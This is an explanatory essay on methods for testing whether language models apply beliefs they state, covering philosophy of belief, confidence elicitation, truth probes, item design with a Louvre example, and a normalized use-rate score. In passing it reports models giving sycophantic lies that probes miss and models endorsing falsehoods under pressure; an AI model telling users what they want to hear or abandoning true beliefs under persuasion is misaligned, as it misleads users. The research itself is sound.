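# Testing whether language models use their stated beliefs consistently across contexts

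## What it means for a language model to use a belief

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. People ask them for facts and also give them tasks, and a model that states a fact correctly does not always apply it when doing a task. Researchers therefore test whether a model that affirms a claim when asked directly also takes it into account in other contexts where it is relevant.

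A model might tell a user that the local parcel shop is closed on Mondays and that nobody can collect a parcel from a closed shop. When the user later asks for a list of errands for Monday, the model might still include collecting a parcel from that shop.

In this example, p is "the shop is closed on Mondays" and q is "nobody can collect a parcel there on a Monday". The model's stated beliefs are the propositions it affirms when asked directly, whether or not it believes anything in the way people do. It affirmed p, so p is one of them. It also affirmed a general rule about closed shops, which for this shop amounts to the conditional "if p then q". Inferring q from p and "if p then q" is called modus ponens. The errand list is the target context, a separate task in which q should make a difference although nobody mentions p or the conditional there. One bad list could be a fluke, so a tester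 needs many cases with the same structure. The use rate is the share of cases in which the model answers or acts in line with q, out of those in which it has affirmed both premises.

### Belief as a role

Many philosophers and cognitive scientists identify a belief by its role, a view known as functionalism. The entry on belief in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science divides this role into input conditions (what causes the belief, usually evidence), internal conditions (how it interacts with other mental states) and output conditions (what actions it leads to). Someone who believes that it is raining has typically seen or heard the rain, treats it as settled when thinking about anything the rain bears on, and acts in ways that would get them what they want if it were raining.

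Saying "it's raining" is only a small part of believing it. A person could learn to give the right answer about the weather in a language they don't speak, and nobody would expect them to pack an umbrella as a result. There is more reason than usual to suspect this gap between saying and believing in language models, because developers train them to produce sentences. Such training teaches a model to assent to a claim more easily than it teaches the other parts of believing it.

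Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, used the internal part of the role to distinguish beliefs from the other information-bearing states that help produce them, which he called subdoxastic, roughly "below belief". His main example is grammar. Native speakers can consistently sort new sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical ones, but mostly can't explain how. Suppose they do it with stored rules, including a rule r, and a speaker comes to believe that if r, then the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. The speaker will not conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because the stored rule helps them process sentences but doesn't combine with the conditional in their reasoning. Someone who explicitly believes r, even wrongly, is likely to draw the conclusion.

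Stich calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous" because, given suitable further beliefs, almost any belief can help lead to almost any other. The stored rule is more isolated and contributes only to a narrow range of judgements about language. Stich's claim is that someone who believes p and comes to believe "if p then q" *may well* come to believe q, not that people draw every conclusion open to them. It would be odd to hold a language model to a stricter standard.

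Stich also named a second mark of belief, access: people can generally report what they believe. The grammar rule lacks both marks, but another of his cases is harder to classify. In experiments by the psychologist E. H. Hess, men preferred one of two nearly identical portraits because someone had enlarged its pupils, but they could not say how the portraits differed. Some might have noticed the difference if asked about the pupils. Stich thinks the question would then have caused them to form a new belief, whereas a question about one's mother's maiden name brings up an existing one. Questioning a language model raises the same problem, since asking about p may produce the state that the tester hoped to detect.

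The parcel case is the reverse, with assent present and integration missing. A later post on the philosophy blog Brains, also titled *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, considers a person with this combination, who is ready to judge that p and believes that if p then Chomsky is mistaken, but has no disposition to put the two together. This sounds contrived for a human being, but nobody can rule it out for a language model without testing.

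### One web or many fragments

How much news about the shop should affect a person's other beliefs depends on how the mind stores beliefs. Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, compare two models. In the first, all of a person's beliefs form a single web. The entire web bears on reasoning and action at once, and when one belief changes, the others adjust to stay consistent with it. In the second, which they defend, beliefs are stored in separate fragments that the mind can access independently. The mind repairs contradictions within a fragment but may leave those between fragments unresolved, and it may store several copies of the same belief.

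Suppose that a person who believes a shop is open every day learns that it now closes on Mondays. If beliefs form a web, the person revises everything that depends on the opening hours, including their errands and a promise to collect a neighbour's parcel. If beliefs form fragments, the person updates only the fragment in use at the time. The old belief remains in the fragment that guides their weekly routine, so they set off for the shop on Monday even though they would have given the right hours if asked.

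Real people sometimes use inconsistent beliefs in different settings. The philosopher David Lewis reported that he used to think Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and the two were roughly parallel. Each belief worked well in its own setting, and for a while he did not consider all three together.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum draw part of their evidence from conditioning. A dog learns in one room that a bell means food. In a second room, the trainer rings the bell without food until the dog stops salivating. Back in the first room, the bell makes the dog salivate again. Researchers have seen such recoveries after as many as 160 trials of unlearning. The recovery would make sense if the dog stored separate copies of what it learned, each tied to a context. But a learned association, in which one thing brings up another because the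 two have occurred together, is quite different from a belief with logical consequences. A defender of the web of belief can also explain many human inconsistencies as slips in a system that normally removes them.

If a language model's beliefs form a web, its use rate should hardly change when the tester changes the topic or wording of the target context in ways that don't matter. If its beliefs are fragmented, the rate should be high where the target context resembles the settings in which the model learned p, and fall as the resemblance fades. A low use rate would not reveal much about how the model stores its beliefs, however. Bendaña and Mandelbaum admit that they have no idea how to tell badly organised information from information that a poor search fails to find, and the parcel test cannot distinguish them either.

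### Weights, prompt and written reasoning

A language model is a neural network, a large collection of simple computing units joined by connections whose numerical strengths are called weights. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains that developers first adjust the weights over an enormous body of text until the network predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well, and then train it further on example conversations and on people's rankings of its replies. After that, the weights mostly stay fixed, and they hold whatever the model retains from training.

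A model's other source of information is the prompt, which is all the text it is given at a particular moment: instructions, the user's messages, attached documents and its own earlier replies. A mechanism called attention lets the network use earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. A model can use a new fact from the prompt immediately, but doing so doesn't change the weights, so the next conversation starts from the same state as the last. Many products partly compensate for this with outside components. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) lists document retrieval, external memory and tools as examples. A tester has to know which of these are switched on.

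In the parcel case, suppose the user told the model the opening hours on Friday and asked for the errand list in a new conversation on Sunday. Without a memory feature, the model no longer has the information, so overlooking the hours is not a failure to use a belief. A test across separate conversations makes sense only for propositions that the model holds in its weights, either from ordinary training or because researchers planted them there by further training. Within a single conversation, the premises may appear a few lines earlier, and the model only has to use text it can still read, which is a different and probably easier task.

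A long prompt can also change the stated belief. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) treats a model's stated beliefs and its actions as separate quantities. The probability of a response y to a question x is p(y | x, ∅) when nothing precedes the question and p(y | x, c) when earlier text c does. The probability of an action is written the same way. Stated beliefs and actions can each change, whether or not anyone tries to persuade the model. For example, a model may affirm at the start of a conversation that the shop is closed on Mondays, stop affirming it after reading forty pages, and then plan a Monday collection, consistent with its new view.

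Starting each conversation with no memory of the others is also an advantage, because a tester can ask about p in one conversation, ask about the conditional in a second, and set the task in a third, and the earlier questions cannot remind the model of anything. Psychologists cannot do this with human subjects.

Models can also write out reasoning before they answer, which researchers call chain of thought. Each sentence the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. A model planning the errands might write "the shop is closed on Mondays", and the remaining inference is easy once that premise is in its input. A model that has to answer at once must combine p and the conditional inside the network, a process called latent inference. Use rates therefore measure different abilities with and without written reasoning, and a model could do well with it and badly without it.

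### Whether models have beliefs at all

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) makes the best-known case for caution in saying that language models have beliefs. A model asked which country lies south of Rwanda may reply "Burundi", but on Shanahan's account it is really predicting which words are likely to follow, given the statistics of human text. Knowing that "Burundi" is a likely next word is different from knowing where Burundi is. Belief in the full sense requires the ability to revise what one believes in light of evidence from the world, and a bare model has no access to the world. Shanahan finds talk of belief less out of place for the larger system built around the model, and does not rule out that such a system could have beliefs in the full sense.

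He is less sure about reasoning. Modus ponens is valid whatever its premises are about. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, and we can see this without ever having encountered a squirgle. So we can ask whether a model reasons from p to q even though it lacks access to the world.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think the argument about next words goes wrong earlier, when it moves from what developers trained a system to do to a conclusion about how the system does it. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and humans track the truth at least some of the time because it helps them do that. Keeping track of what is true might likewise help a network predict text. This seems right, but it shows only that models could have something like beliefs.

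To find out whether they do, Herrmann and Levinstein would look inside the network for a state that marks sentences as true or false, and they set four conditions for calling it belief-like, each a matter of degree:

- **Accuracy:** the state is mostly right on questions where one would expect the model to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it respects logic and survives rewording, so that "Paris is in France and Proust was French" gets the same verdict with its halves swapped.
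- **Uniformity:** one method of reading it works across subjects, for cities as well as for numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on the state in working out what to write.

They illustrate the last condition with an imagined experiment. A model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella rather than a newspaper or an apple. Researchers then alter the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that it registers as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was using that state.

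No single condition is enough to identify a belief. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested other researchers' method for telling from a network's internal activity whether a sentence is true. On a set of common facts, its accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once they added sentences containing "not". The method had evidently detected something that merely accompanied truth in the original sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein also doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs, partly because they saw so little behaviour to examine in 2024. That reason is weaker now that assistants search the web, operate other software and converse with one another, as Shevlin (2026) notes in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*. Shevlin also argues that belief is a fairly "shallow" concept, which people can apply without much regard to how a system works inside.

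In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin (2026) inferred a single hidden quantity from a model's outputs, interpreted it as a degree of belief, and tested whether it helped predict the model's responses to new prompts. It helped enough with highly capable models that he called belief a useful description of them.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers uses the term "quasi-belief", which leaves open whether models have real beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief that p if one can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes p. One objection is that models are too erratic to be interpreted this way, and Chalmers replies that a core of consistency is enough. How large that core is, and where models stop being consistent, are empirical questions, and a use rate is one way to measure this.

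The parcel test is worth running whichever theory of belief is right, because it tests whether a system's answers are a guide to its plans. Shanahan's caution does not affect that practical question, since a user who follows the errand list will still find the shop shut. If belief is a pattern of dispositions, a low use rate counts directly against saying that the model believes p, because part of the pattern is missing. If beliefs are stored representations, the same result could mean either that the model has no such representation or that it has one but did not use it in planning. To tell which, a tester would also need the kind of internal evidence that Herrmann and Levinstein ask for.

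## Establishing what the model believes before testing it

A model that plans a Monday trip to the parcel shop may have failed to use a belief about the opening hours, or it may never have had one. To rule out the second explanation, the tester runs a premise check before setting the errand task, asking about the opening hours and about collecting parcels from closed shops in separate conversations. The tester keeps the item only if the model affirms both p and the conditional. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, also asked about beliefs and decisions in separate conversations, because studies with people show that stating a belief can change what they do next.

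Asking about each premise once is not enough to establish that the model believes it. Suppose a model affirms p 80% of the time when asked, affirms the conditional equally often, and the two answers vary independently. It will affirm both 64% of the time, so many such items will pass a check that asks only once. In the target context, the model will again accept both premises only 64% of the time. Its use rate could then be near 64% even if it drew the right conclusion whenever it accepted both, and the tester would mistake unstable beliefs for bad reasoning.

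The premise check establishes what the model believes, whether or not the belief is true. A model that firmly but wrongly believes the shop is closed on Mondays should still leave it off Monday's list. Most research on elicitation (getting a belief or a degree of confidence out of a model) measures whether a model's confidence predicts that its answers are correct, so the results are only a rough guide for a premise check.

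### Asking, counting and reading probabilities

Testers mostly use five methods. The relative costs of stated probabilities, token probabilities and sampling below follow *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026).

| Method | What it measures | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Whether the model assents to p in one wording | One short reply |
| Stated probability | The number the model gives when asked how likely p is | One short reply |
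| Token probability | How likely the network makes "yes", or some other answer, as its next output | One reply, plus access to token probabilities |
| Repeated sampling | How often separate replies agree | One reply per sample |
| Probe | Whether the network's internal activity for p resembles its activity for true sentences | Access to that activity, plus many sentences labelled true or false |

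A direct question shows whether the model assents to p in that wording, but it is weaker evidence of any underlying belief. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that a model can answer questions about its beliefs without using any internal record of them. It only has to produce a reasonable reply, and everything in the prompt can affect that reply.

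A model's reply can also leave out information that the network has. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their assistant-trained versions. Probes distinguished true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, even when the statements contained a negation, yet several of the base models answered wrongly. Assistant training corrected those answers, but it made answers worse on average on another task, judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text.

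Asking a model to state its confidence as a number can distinguish one that is 60% sure of p from one that is 99% sure, though both may say yes when asked whether p is true. In practice, the numbers cluster at the high end. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites measurements in which most stated confidence fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small assistant models report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

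A model's measured confidence also depends on how the question is asked. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen models for their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as a label such as "fairly confident", and as a choice between answering and passing, where a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. The correlations between the three measures were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, although measures of a single degree of belief should correlate strongly. Under that scoring, answering has a positive expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, but the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

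Stated probabilities are far more informative in stronger models. In the best models Smolin tested, a single stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of a belief inferred from all the model's other answers. Yamin and colleagues also found only small gaps between stated beliefs and decisions in the strongest models. A stated probability is therefore a decent measure of what a frontier model believes, but a poor one for the small open models that researchers often use to study model internals.

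Token probabilities depend heavily on the preceding text, although they look more objective because testers don't have to trust the model's own report. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The average probability of the answer was 0.149 after a bare question, but 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability. The ranking of the answers also changed, so rescaling the probabilities would not fix the problem. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, changing the prompt changed whether token probabilities or stated ones looked better. A tester who uses token probabilities should therefore use the same prompt for every item, compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and give little weight to the absolute values.

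Repeated sampling takes more compute than other ways of asking, but it is usually worth it. Ghosh and colleagues drew ten answers to each question and found that agreement among them separated right answers from wrong ones about twice as well as stated confidence did. However, the answers will also agree perfectly if the model misreads the question the same way every time. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that frontier models rarely contradict themselves when asked the same question again, whereas models finetuned on narrow material often do. Repeating one wording may therefore expose inconsistency in a finetuned model, but it will probably reveal little about a frontier model, for which it makes more sense to vary the wording.

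### Reading the answer from inside the network

A probe uses the model's internal activity instead of its reply. Researchers feed the model sentences they have labelled true or false, record the network's activity at the end of each sentence, and train a small classifier to predict the label from that activity. They then apply the classifier to new sentences. If it works, it reveals which sentences the network treats as true, even when the model's replies contradict this.

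Levinstein and Herrmann's probe, which failed on sentences containing "not", was of this kind and read a 33-billion-parameter model from Meta. When trained only on sentences without negation, it was 37% to 41% accurate on negated scientific facts such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than chance. Adding the non-negated versions of those facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data raised its accuracy to only 53% to 60%. Levinstein and Herrmann also rebuilt a method that needs no labels and looks for a pattern that gives a sentence and its negation probabilities adding up to one. It was right 50% to 57% of the time, mostly because the probes had learned to detect the word "not".

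More varied training sentences can fix a particular failure of this kind, but Levinstein and Herrmann also object in principle. Any set of sentences that people can confidently label will consist largely of well-known truths and obvious falsehoods, so "true and commonly believed" fits the labels as well as "true" does, and it also obeys the adding-up rule. Even an accurate probe may not be reading the model's beliefs. Similarly, you could make good forecasts by reversing your uncle's share tips if they were reliably wrong, but your forecasts wouldn't be his opinions.

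Probes have improved considerably since then. *Truth is Universal* responded to the negation failure with a probe that reached 94% accuracy on simple true and false statements. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) traced the failure through the layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" got negated sentences almost exactly backwards in early layers, but got them right by the middle layers. Layer depth can't fully explain the 2023 result, since Levinstein and Herrmann took their readings from late layers of an older model.

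The remaining weaknesses matter more for a premise check. Poulis and colleagues found that probes generalize poorly to statements whose truth depends on counting or on several steps of arithmetic. This suggests that probes may also struggle with conditionals, though the study did not test any. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports near-perfect probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. These transferred across five types of truth but missed sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. The training examples can contribute to such failures. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that if the model gives the answer the situation calls for in every training example, a probe cannot distinguish that answer from the truth.

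A probe is therefore most useful as a second check on the model's stated beliefs. If a model affirms p and a well-tested probe classifies p as false, the tester has reason to recheck the item. Beliefs that researchers planted through training are a harder case.

### Separating a belief from a reaction to the wording

A model may say that the shop is closed on Mondays because it holds that belief, or because the wording of the question led it to say yes. To help tell which, a tester can reword the question while still asking about the same fact. "Does the shop close on Mondays?" and "Is Monday one of the days when the shop doesn't open?" should both get a yes. "Is the shop open on Mondays?" should get a no, but a model that agrees with everything will say yes. "Is it open or closed on Mondays?" and "Is it closed or open on Mondays?" should get the same answer, but they won't if the model habitually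 picks the first option or the last. Each version needs its own conversation, or the model may repeat its earlier answer.

Asking about things the model ought to deny also helps. Laubrock borrows a distinction from psychology between sensitivity, the ability to tell two kinds of case apart, and the criterion, a general readiness to give one answer. If the model also answers yes when asked whether the shop closes on Tuesdays, which it has no reason to think, its yes about Mondays is more likely to reflect a low criterion for saying yes than a belief.

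Next, the tester pushes back a little. Asking "Are you sure?" is enough. Saying "I thought it was open" is a different kind of challenge, because a customer might well know the opening hours and a sensible listener might change their answer.

*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) uses the severe version of this test. It tests whether models hold any commitments so central that they keep them even when they can't answer an argument. The researchers chose five false statements, including that the Earth is flat, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain and that 2 + 2 = 5. Sixteen models began by rejecting these statements. The researchers then appealed to friendship and trust, argued that a system trained on text cannot really know anything, used the model's own concessions against it, and criticised its way of arguing. They ran each combination of model and statement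 five times.

Every model endorsed a falsehood or suspended judgement at least once. The eight models from October 2025 typically did so within three to eight turns. Some of the eight from February 2026 gave in only to the philosophical arguments, not to the appeals to friendship. Sokol and colleagues take this as evidence that the propositions were not core beliefs for these models. But they counted a model as giving in if it did so in any of five runs, and they do not report how often this happened. They also could not rule out that the models were just playing along.

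A premise check should be less severe than this. If an item had to survive every line of attack, nothing would pass, not even 2 + 2 = 4, though models plainly use arithmetic. The tester needs to know whether the model will still hold p in an ordinary conversation about planning errands, and one mild challenge is a much closer test of that.

### Beliefs that change during a conversation

Asking in fresh conversations only shows what the model believes when it has read nothing else. If the errand task comes at the end of a long session, the model may no longer hold p. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* tested this kind of change by asking GPT-5 to choose between two opposing statements, having it debate another model for ten rounds, and asking again. GPT-5 changed its choice 54.7% of the time, and its answers on a 0–100 scale of agreement moved by 29.2 points on average.

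The topics were moral dilemmas and requests that raise safety concerns, and the researchers had picked safety requests on which the two models already disagreed. A belief about a shop's opening hours should be much harder to shift. Still, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its choices on political questions just from reading long political texts, with nobody arguing against it. Blanking out the sentences most closely related to a question did not reliably reduce the shift, so a tester can't rule out a shift in a long context just by removing every mention of parcel shops.

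A model's own reasoning can also change its beliefs. Smolin had two models reason about uncertain cases several times and then state a probability. About half the variation in the probabilities for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came first. If the model will reason in writing during the errand task, it should also do so in the premise check.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, checked on a model partway through a conversation. In their version of twenty questions, a model secretly picks one of ten numbers, or one of ten things, and answers yes-or-no questions from a second model. After each turn, the researchers asked which target the model had picked, but they did so in a copy of the conversation so that the original could continue without the question.

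GPT-4o changed its number on 43% of turns and at least once in every game, although its yes-or-no answers never contradicted one another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its number on every turn, but when it chose among things instead of numbers, it changed its choice on only 12% of turns. The targets did not change when the prompt stated them. By contrast, a similar game in *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025) penalises only contradictory answers, so a model could win it while switching to a different secret that fits its earlier answers.

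I suspect

 that many of these models never had a secret to forget. Nobody had written the choice down, and each question may have prompted a new choice that fitted the answers so far. This is Stich's worry about questions that create the state they are meant to detect. A premise check should therefore stick to propositions that the model learned in training or can read in its prompt. The copying trick is useful in its own right, because it lets a tester ask about p at the very moment of the errand task without reminding the model of it.

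### Checking the conditional

A model that knows the shop is closed on Mondays may still plan a Monday collection because it doesn't accept that a closed shop hands out no parcels. Some shops, for example, have lockers outside. The tester therefore needs to check separately whether the model accepts the conditional "if the shop is closed on Mondays, nobody can collect a parcel there on a Monday". The tester can ask whether the conditional is true, or ask the model to suppose that the shop is closed on Mondays and say how likely it is that nobody can collect a parcel there that day.

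The answers can come apart. Logic textbooks usually treat "if p then q" as true whenever p is false or q is true. On that reading its probability is

P(if p then q) = 1 − P(p) × (1 − P(q | p)),

where P(q | p) is the probability of q on the supposition of p. Take a model that gives p a probability of only 10%, and gives q 20% on the supposition of p. The conditional comes out at 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 92%, so the model could confidently affirm it merely because it doubts p. If the model is 95% sure of p, the same sum gives 24%, and the problem largely disappears.

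Asking a model whether it accepts "if p, then q" might get a different answer from asking it to suppose p and then judge q, even though people often seem to judge everyday conditionals by making that supposition. For example, a model might agree with a familiar-sounding rule about closed shops but bring up lockers when asked to imagine a closed shop. The supposition question is the better guide here because it is closer to what the model has to do in the errand task. Whether the model believes p still needs a separate check, because the supposition question tells the model to assume p.

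A high P(q | p) can also mislead because q may be likely whether or not p is true. If the parcel counter never operates on Mondays, the model should avoid Monday even if it thinks the rest of the shop is open. The tester should therefore also ask how likely q is if p is false. If the two probabilities are close, we can't tell from a correct errand list whether the model used p.

Doubts about the premises also combine to make the conclusion less certain. The probability of q is at least P(p) × P(q | p). If both of these probabilities are 90%, q is at least 81% likely, and the model has good reason to drop the Monday trip. If both are 70%, the minimum is 49%, and leaving the trip on the list might be sensible.

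### Which items pass

A workable rule is to keep an item only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The model affirms p in at least 19 of 20 fresh conversations, four for each of five versions: the plain question, a paraphrase, the negated form, and a choice between two options in each order.
2. It denies a similar but unsupported proposition, such as that the shop closes on Tuesdays, in at least nine of ten conversations.
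3. It keeps to p after a single "Are you sure?" in at least four of five conversations.
4. It affirms the conditional as reliably as condition 1 requires for p, gives q at least 90% on the supposition of p, and gives q a clearly lower probability on the supposition that p is false. With a small model, whose stated probabilities mean little, the tester counts yes and no answers instead.
5. If the target context follows a long conversation, the model still affirms p in a copy of that conversation.

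The exact numbers are a matter of judgement, and the tester should fix them before seeing any target answers. If the 20 answers are independent, the first condition passes about 98% of propositions that the model affirms 99% of the time, and about 7% of those it affirms 80% of the time. A weak model may lose most of its items, and those that remain will be the beliefs it holds most firmly. The tester should therefore publish the number of failures alongside the use rate, because a use rate of 90% on 30 remaining items is very little evidence about the 470 that failed.

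## Designing test items and scoring the answers

The parcel shop can't serve as a real test item because it doesn't exist, so no model learned its opening hours in training. A test across separate conversations needs a p that the model already holds in its weights. One candidate is that the Louvre closes on Tuesdays.

### Building an item

- **p:** The Louvre is closed on Tuesdays.
- **If p then q:** If the Louvre is closed on Tuesdays, visitors can't see the *Mona Lisa* on a Tuesday.
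- **q:** Visitors can't see the *Mona Lisa* on a Tuesday.
- **Target context:** "I'll be in Paris for one day, a Tuesday. I love Leonardo da Vinci and have never seen one of his paintings. Please plan my day."

The tester runs the premise check on p and the conditional, then sends the request in a new conversation. A plan that includes going inside the Louvre is a miss, and any other plan is a hit. The tester should settle this rule before seeing any answers, because some plans will be hard to classify. For example, the model might schedule the Louvre for ten o'clock and advise the user to check the opening hours. It seems fair to call that a miss, since a model using q would not have scheduled the visit.

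The remark about Leonardo gives the model a strong reason to include the Louvre. Without it, many plans would omit the museum simply because Paris has plenty of other attractions, and those plans would count as hits. The tester leaves any mention of closing days or closed museums out of the request, but includes the word "Tuesday" because the model would otherwise have to work out the day of the week from the date. The tester also switches off web search so that the model can't look up the hours instead of using what it believes.

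Asking the model to plan a day out also makes its score depend less on its ability. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) points out that most consistency tests use questions with a right answer, so the results partly reflect how good the model is at the task. In the paper's own multiple-choice questions, every option is correct. Similarly, there are many good ways to spend a Tuesday in Paris, and only a visit to the Louvre, which is closed on Tuesdays, counts against the model.

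In the museum item, acting on q means leaving something out. Other items should require the model to include something, or a model that writes short plans will score well whether or not it uses q. A packing list for Melbourne in July works, because July is winter there and the list should include a warm coat. If the targets are yes-or-no questions, "no" should be the answer that fits q in half of them. *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) discusses earlier evidence that models say yes too readily, but finds the opposite bias for claims about what must be the case, so a tester can't assume that the bias always runs in one direction.

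A useful test needs hundreds of items, and a language model can draft them. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used a model to generate sets of logically related forecasting questions. Combining questions at random produced some unrelated pairings, such as a question about SpaceX's value if Sri Lanka grows more rice. They therefore had a model rate 2,000 combinations for relevance and kept the best 200 for each type of check. They used another model call to reject sets that lacked the intended logical structure. For the museum item, the equivalent check would test whether q follows and whether the request gives away a premise.

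### What each control rules out

A plan that leaves out the Louvre is weak evidence that the model used q. Four more versions of the item help rule out other explanations.

| Version | Museum example | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| p denied | The same request for a Thursday | The model often leaves the Louvre out for other reasons |
| Unrelated conditional | A request to photograph the Louvre's glass pyramid from the courtyard on a Tuesday | The model avoids anything that combines "Louvre" and "Tuesday" |
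| q back to p | A friend failed to see the paintings at an unfamiliar museum on a Tuesday | The model treats p and q as things that go together, in either direction |
| Both premises in the prompt | The original request, with p and the conditional stated first | The model can't do the task even with the premises in view |

For the first control, the tester confirms that the model states that the Louvre is open on Thursdays. The two requests then differ only in the day of the week. If the model omits the Louvre as often on Thursdays as on Tuesdays, its belief about Tuesdays isn't affecting its plans.

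The second control keeps p but removes the link between p and the choice. When the premises are in the prompt, the tester can replace the conditional with an irrelevant one, such as "if a museum's café is full, visitors can eat outside". *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) describes how to write such neutral sentences. They are 5 to 15 words long, stay on the same topic, use different names and numbers, and neither support nor contradict the answer.

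When the premises are in the model's weights, however, the tester can't remove a conditional the model already accepts and has to change the target instead. The courtyard request works if the model agrees, when asked separately, that the courtyard stays open while the museum is closed. If the model still steers the user away from the Louvre, it is probably reacting to an association between the museum and the day.

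People often infer p from "if p, then q" and q, a fallacy called affirming the consequent. In a 1989 experiment by the psychologist Ruth Byrne, participants read that if a woman has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library. They then read that she would study late. According to *A Quantitative Symbolic Approach to Individual Human Reasoning* (2022), 71% concluded that she had an essay to finish. Only 13% did so in a group that had also read about another reason for her to study late.

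The museum version needs a museum whose closing day the model can't state. The friend might have arrived on a Tuesday during a strike, so the failed visit doesn't establish that the museum closes on Tuesdays, but it does make a Tuesday closure more likely. Suppose that one museum in seven closes on Tuesdays, and that visitors fail to get into an open museum one time in ten. The failed visit then raises the probability of a Tuesday closure from 14% to about 63%. The tester should therefore count only flat assertions that the museum closes on Tuesdays as errors, and report them separately from the other controls.

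When the prompt includes both premises, the model doesn't have to recall anything. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) used a similar check before testing whether models bet in line with their own forecasts. They asked seven models to bet on a fair coin at odds implying a 25% or 75% chance of heads. GPT-4o and two Gemini models always bet the ideal amount, but the small model Gemma 2 9B backed the wrong side in two of the four set-ups. If Gemma then bets against its own forecast, it may be because it is bad at betting.

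### Three rates and one score

The tester now has three rates:

- **U, the use rate:** the share of items passing the premise check on which the model behaves in line with q.
- **B, the baseline rate:** the share of matched control items on which it behaves that way although nothing it affirmed supports q.
- **C, the ceiling rate:** the share of items on which it behaves in line with q when both premises are in the prompt.

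The Thursday requests supply B. If the courtyard requests give a higher rate, the tester should use that rate as the stricter comparison. The normalized score is

score = (U − B) / (C − B).

The score is 0 when the model does no better than in the controls, and 1 when it does as well as it does with the premises in view. Values in between can be read as the share s of items on which the model uses its premises, assuming it performs at the ceiling level C on those items and at the control level B on the rest. Its overall performance is then U = s × C + (1 − s) × B, and solving for s gives the score.

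Here is an example with invented numbers. A tester writes 400 items, and 320 pass the premise check. The model acts in line with q on 208 of those 320, so U = 65%. It does so on 112 of the matched controls, so B = 35%, and on 304 of the items with both premises in the prompt, so C = 95%. The score is

(65 − 35) / (95 − 35) = 30 / 60 = 0.5.

Under the simple interpretation, the model used its premises on about half the items. If the baseline had been 60%, with the same U and C, the score would have been 0.14.

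This interpretation is approximate. A model might draw conclusions better from its own settled beliefs than from sentences in a prompt, which it could take for a trick, and the score could then exceed 1. The score also becomes unreliable when B and C are close together. If U is 93%, B is 90% and C is 95%, the score is 0.6, but with 320 items its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 1.3. Items with these rates are too easy to get right without using p. The tester should publish all three rates with the score so that readers can see when B and C are too close.

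### How precise the score is

The 320 items are a sample from all the items the tester could have written. A different sample would have produced a somewhat different score. To estimate how different, the tester can resample the items:

1. Draw 320 items at random from the 320, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep each item together with its control and ceiling versions, and recalculate the score.
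3. Repeat this 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

In the invented example, the interval is about 0.40 to 0.60 if results on the three versions of an item are unrelated, and narrower if the model tends to produce the same result on an item's test and control versions. The procedure that produces this interval is called bootstrapping. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers it unnecessary for a plain average, which has a standard formula, but accepts it for more complicated statistics. A ratio of differences between three rates is one of those.

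Related items make the interval wider. Suppose the 320 items cover 40 museums, with eight items each, and for each museum the model gets all eight right or all eight wrong. The test then provides only as much information as 40 independent items, and the interval widens to about 0.22 to 0.78. The tester should therefore resample whole museums instead of single items. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test, which asks many questions about each passage.

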